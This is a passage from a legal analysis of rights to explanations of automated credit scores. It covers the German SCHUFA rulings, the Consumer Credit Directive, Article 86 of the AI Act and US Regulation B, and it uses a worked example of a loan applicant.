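On 21 October 2026 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, applied these rules in four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of the scores it had passed to its customers over the previous year. For enquiries from the same bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. SCHUFA gave no reason in the letter for this tenfold difference.

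He sued for an explanation, but the court in Chemnitz ruled against him on this point. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court of Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weight of the criteria that most strongly influenced his score and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft* (roughly, how informative it is). It didn't order SCHUFA to disclose the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed.

SCHUFA won all four appeals. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden judgments "insofar as it was decided against the defendant" (translation from Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*) and sent the cases back to Dresden for new hearings. So nobody has yet won an explanation in these cases, but the court's written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result.

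The Dresden court's main mistake was to treat the score's actual effect on the man as irrelevant. According to the Federal Court of Justice, calculating a score is a decision, which SCHUFA makes automatically, but the person has a right to an explanation only if someone else relied decisively on the score in dealing with them. This may exclude the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information. The Dresden court has to find out whether that is true.

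A refused applicant can hardly prove what a bank relied on, because the bank holds the evidence. The court therefore requires the applicant to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed at around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Six higher regional courts had demanded more from applicants. The court was also not persuaded by the argument that banks must by law assess creditworthiness for themselves, because such a duty doesn't show how much weight the score carries in practice.

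If the score was decisive, SCHUFA's 2023 letter was insufficient. It listed types of data, such as past payment problems and the length of the person's credit history, and rated each on a scale from "++" down to minus signs. The court held that SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at these ratings and weights the types of data against one another. It must also explain obvious inconsistencies, such as very different scores for the same person. It can't refuse merely by asserting that this would reveal a business secret.

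The German standard would give the applicant more information than a single counterfactual would. Suppose Ada's lender sent her a table with "+" for income, "−" for debt and "−" for years at her address. She couldn't tell whether paying off 1,000 euros of debt would gain her 0.8 points or 8. Under the German standard, the lender would have to tell her how it rates a debt of 10,000 euros and how much that rating counts relative to her income. It would not have to send her every step of the arithmetic, though with three inputs that would be the simplest way to comply.

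LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, had already held that people can demand to know which data influenced their score, in what way and with what weight. It also classified a score as a statement of fact rather than an opinion, reasoning that it results from a scientifically established procedure. The Federal Court of Justice nevertheless found no right in the GDPR to see the evidence for such a statement, because it considered information about a scoring model's scientific soundness to be beyond the right of access. A German applicant can therefore demand that SCHUFA explain what caused a score, but cannot use the GDPR to demand evidence that the score is justified.

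### Before or after the harm

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption and calls it a rule of lightning and thunder. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows, courts will assume that the score caused the refusal. But Hubrig objects that people can find out how their score was calculated only after they have lost a loan or a flat, so a right meant to give them control over their data has become a way of limiting damage.

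The objection is strong if explanations are meant to let people plan or to let the public check the system. Someone who wants to buy a home next year would benefit from knowing now how the score works. The objection is weaker if explanations are meant to help people contest decisions, because there is nothing to contest before a refusal. Janal (2026) had criticised the lower courts three weeks before the judgments, in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*. The title refers to a "principle of ineffectiveness", a play on the EU's principle of effectiveness, which requires that people can use their rights in practice. The Federal Court of Justice based its presumption on the EU principle, so the applicants got much of what the critics wanted on the question of proof.

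Article 13 of the GDPR also requires a company that collects data from people to tell them, when it collects the data, about any automated decisions it will make and the logic involved. On 8 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a fine based on Articles 13 and 22. The Dutch data protection authority had found that Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low, and that persistently low reviews led to permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked.

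The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, and there is no final judgment. The announcement barely addresses most of Ada's questions. The authority objected that Uber had let software make these decisions alone and hadn't told drivers enough about it, which would be unlawful even if every suspended driver had committed fraud. Drivers also can't learn from the fine what triggered a particular suspension.

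### Loans in the EU since November 2026

A lender can avoid much of Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision and give real weight to other evidence. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans. Its Article 18(8) applies to any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision.

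The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. According to Górski, this includes the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Her letter about a permanent job would be useful because a person reviewing the case can consider it.

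How much lenders must tell applicants could depend on what "risks" means. If the word includes the risk that a score is wrong about someone, lenders will have to give at least a partial answer to the epistemic question, a requirement the German court didn't find in the GDPR. If it covers only risks to people's data, applicants will learn nothing about default rates. The first reading fits the purpose better, because an applicant deciding whether to ask for a review needs to know how often such assessments are wrong. Courts have had almost no time to consider it, though.

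The directive binds governments, which have to turn it into national law. The deadline was 20 November 2025, a year before the rules took effect. Germany missed it, and the Bundestag's committee report on the German bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), is dated 15 April 2026.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a similar right for a wider range of decisions. It covers decisions based on the output of most systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those used for hiring, benefits and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

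| | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Assessments for consumer credit that involve automated processing | Decisions based on most kinds of high-risk AI system |
| Who must explain | The lender | Whoever used the system to decide |
| What they must explain | The assessment, including its logic, risks and effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
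| Right to a review | Yes | Not in this article |

Górski argues that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, because it excludes cases where other EU law already provides the same right. This is right for Ada's loan of 10,000 euros but probably too broad in general. The exclusion applies only "to the extent that" another law provides the right, and the Consumer Credit Directive doesn't cover mortgages. If a bank refuses someone a mortgage on the basis of an AI system's output, that person might therefore still need Article 86.

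It is less clear when people can use the right in Article 86. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for systems like credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is not in the chapter that the Commission wanted to postpone, but it applies only to systems that this chapter classifies as high-risk, so a delay to the chapter would make it uncertain when people could use the right.

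### Specific reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. Telling the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score, or that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards, is not enough.

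The reasons a lender gives for a refusal must be the principal ones, and they must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender therefore can't refuse someone because of her religion and then cite her debt as the reason. It also can't give a better reason that it found afterwards. In this respect, the rule resembles the *Chenery* rule for government agencies.

But the required reasons can include very little detail. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Ada would learn that her two years at her address mattered, but not that more years would have helped, how much they would have helped, or what the cutoff was.

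The commentary also suggests two ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system, each with a different foil. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the cutoff. The average applicant introduced earlier has an income of 50, a debt of 8 and five years at one address. Suppose people at or slightly above the cutoff have an average income of 42, a debt of 5 and two years at one address, which gives them 21 points.

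| Points by which Ada falls short | Income | Debt | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with all applicants | 5 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Compared with people just above the cutoff | 1 | 4 | 0 |

With the first method, the lender would tell Ada that the main reason was length of residence, followed by income. With the second, it would tell her that the main reason was debt, and it might not mention her address. Both letters would be accurate, and the regulation doesn't require either method, though the second comes closer to answering Ada's question.

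In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, issued guidance saying that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by claiming its model is too complicated to understand. The agency also warned that post hoc tools only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the reasons taken from them are accurate. In further guidance in 2023, it told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if the form didn't list the real one.

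The bureau has since retreated from guidance in general and withdrew 67 documents in May 2025. Such documents only interpret the law. The Act and the regulation require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, so withdrawing a guidance document wouldn't remove that duty. But a lender with an opaque model now has less reason to expect the bureau to enforce it.

### Complying without informing anyone

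Górski calls the result of such rules a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally satisfy transparency requirements but consumers understand no more than before. The American example of "length of residence" and SCHUFA's table of plus and minus signs both fit this description well. In Vienna, the authority responsible for enforcing a judgment accepted an answer that didn't enable the customer to understand why they had been judged unable to afford a ten-euro contract.

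In *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined several areas of European and German law and concluded that each requires explanations with different properties. They also found that existing methods don't fully satisfy these requirements, especially because users can't be sure that the explanations are correct. A company could buy a tool, attach its output to every refusal letter and believe in good faith that it was complying, even though some of the explanations were wrong.

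Courts have partly settled what an explanation must contain. In the EU, it must now describe what the company actually did with the person's data, in terms that person can understand. SCHUFA's table fails this test, and so would a copy of a neural network's weights. These standards are substantive, since a company can violate them even if it sends every letter on time. They also make Górski's remedy look less necessary. One complaint behind it was that companies either give consumers formulas they can't read or tell them only that a computer was involved, and the EU Court has ruled out both.

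The answer is partial because it is slow and depends on someone suing. The man in the leading SCHUFA case got his letter in October 2023, and three years later he is waiting for another hearing. Judges also decide whether an explanation is intelligible by reading it, without testing whether a sample of applicants can use it to predict other decisions, even though people often overestimate how well they understand a credit model. A letter could satisfy an experienced judge and still leave most people unable to say how a smaller debt would affect the result.

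An explanation can meet all of these standards without showing whether the score is justified. If years at an address predicted nothing, Ada's lender could still describe its criteria and weights perfectly and comply with the German judgment, but Ada couldn't tell from the explanation that her score was unfounded.

### Where the law requires a justification

The entries below compare Ada's four questions with the duties that the main EU and American rules create towards her personally. Some entries depend on legal interpretations that courts have not yet confirmed.

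| Rule | What produced the score? | Why not approval? | Why believe the score? | Why is refusing right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes | Sometimes, through a counterfactual | No, according to the German court | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Yes | Only if "effects on the decision" includes the cutoff | Perhaps, under "risks" | No, but she can ask for a review |
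| AI Act, Article 86 | In outline | Perhaps, under "main elements" | No | Perhaps, under "main elements" |
| US Regulation B | The principal factors only | Only if the lender chooses that comparison | No | No |

Although the last two columns are nearly empty, lenders do sometimes have to justify their systems, mostly to someone other than the applicant. The GDPR requires a company that evaluates people extensively by automated means to assess in advance whether this is necessary and proportionate, and regulators can ask to see the assessment. In the US, a lender's scoring system can take an applicant's age into account only if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". Ada has no right to see the justification in either case.

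People refused credit by a bank in Germany may now have a better claim to learn how well founded their score is (its *Aussagekraft*) than the claimants in the SCHUFA cases, who relied on the GDPR. The Federal Court of Justice found no right in the GDPR to an explanation of a score's *Aussagekraft*. According to Blasek, a 2024 draft law would have required credit bureaus to give this explanation and to tell people which criteria influenced their scores most strongly. The draft lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term, but Germany has since adopted a new § 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. Pfitzer points to a new rule on explaining a score's *Aussagekraft*.

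The Dresden court's order against SCHUFA used the same two expressions as the 2024 draft. The Federal Court of Justice found both too vague to enforce, so the claimants now have to reword their requests. The objection is fair, but a claimant could make the second expression precise by asking what share of people with the same score had defaulted within a year.

*Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), by Germany's data protection authorities (the Datenschutzkonferenz), describes § 37a as a further exception to the GDPR's ban on automated decisions. The provision also contains lists of criteria, and the authorities want companies to consider the reasoning behind them whenever they rely on their own legitimate interests to justify scoring, even if a person makes the final decision. Parliament thus settles for everyone what scoring may draw on, instead of the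 lender answering that question in a letter.

Governments sometimes face a stricter rule. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a 2022 case about screening airline passengers, the EU Court noted that it may be impossible to find out why an AI system flagged someone, and that this could deprive the person of an effective remedy in court. The Court barred the authorities from using self-learning systems for this purpose, rather than requiring better explanations. The bar would apply even to a system with a good record of catching criminals, which puts the Court closer to Lazar than to Babic and colleagues, at least where the state makes the decision.

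For private loans, the most direct requirement for a justification is in Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which doesn't mention explanations. As quoted by Górski, it requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances", and the information must be necessary and proportionate. Ada's income and debt clearly qualify. Her two years at one address are a financial circumstance only if the lender can connect them to her ability to repay, and a correlation that nobody can explain is a weak connection. The consumer in Hesse asked what a flat had to do with their finances, and a court would have to decide almost exactly that question.
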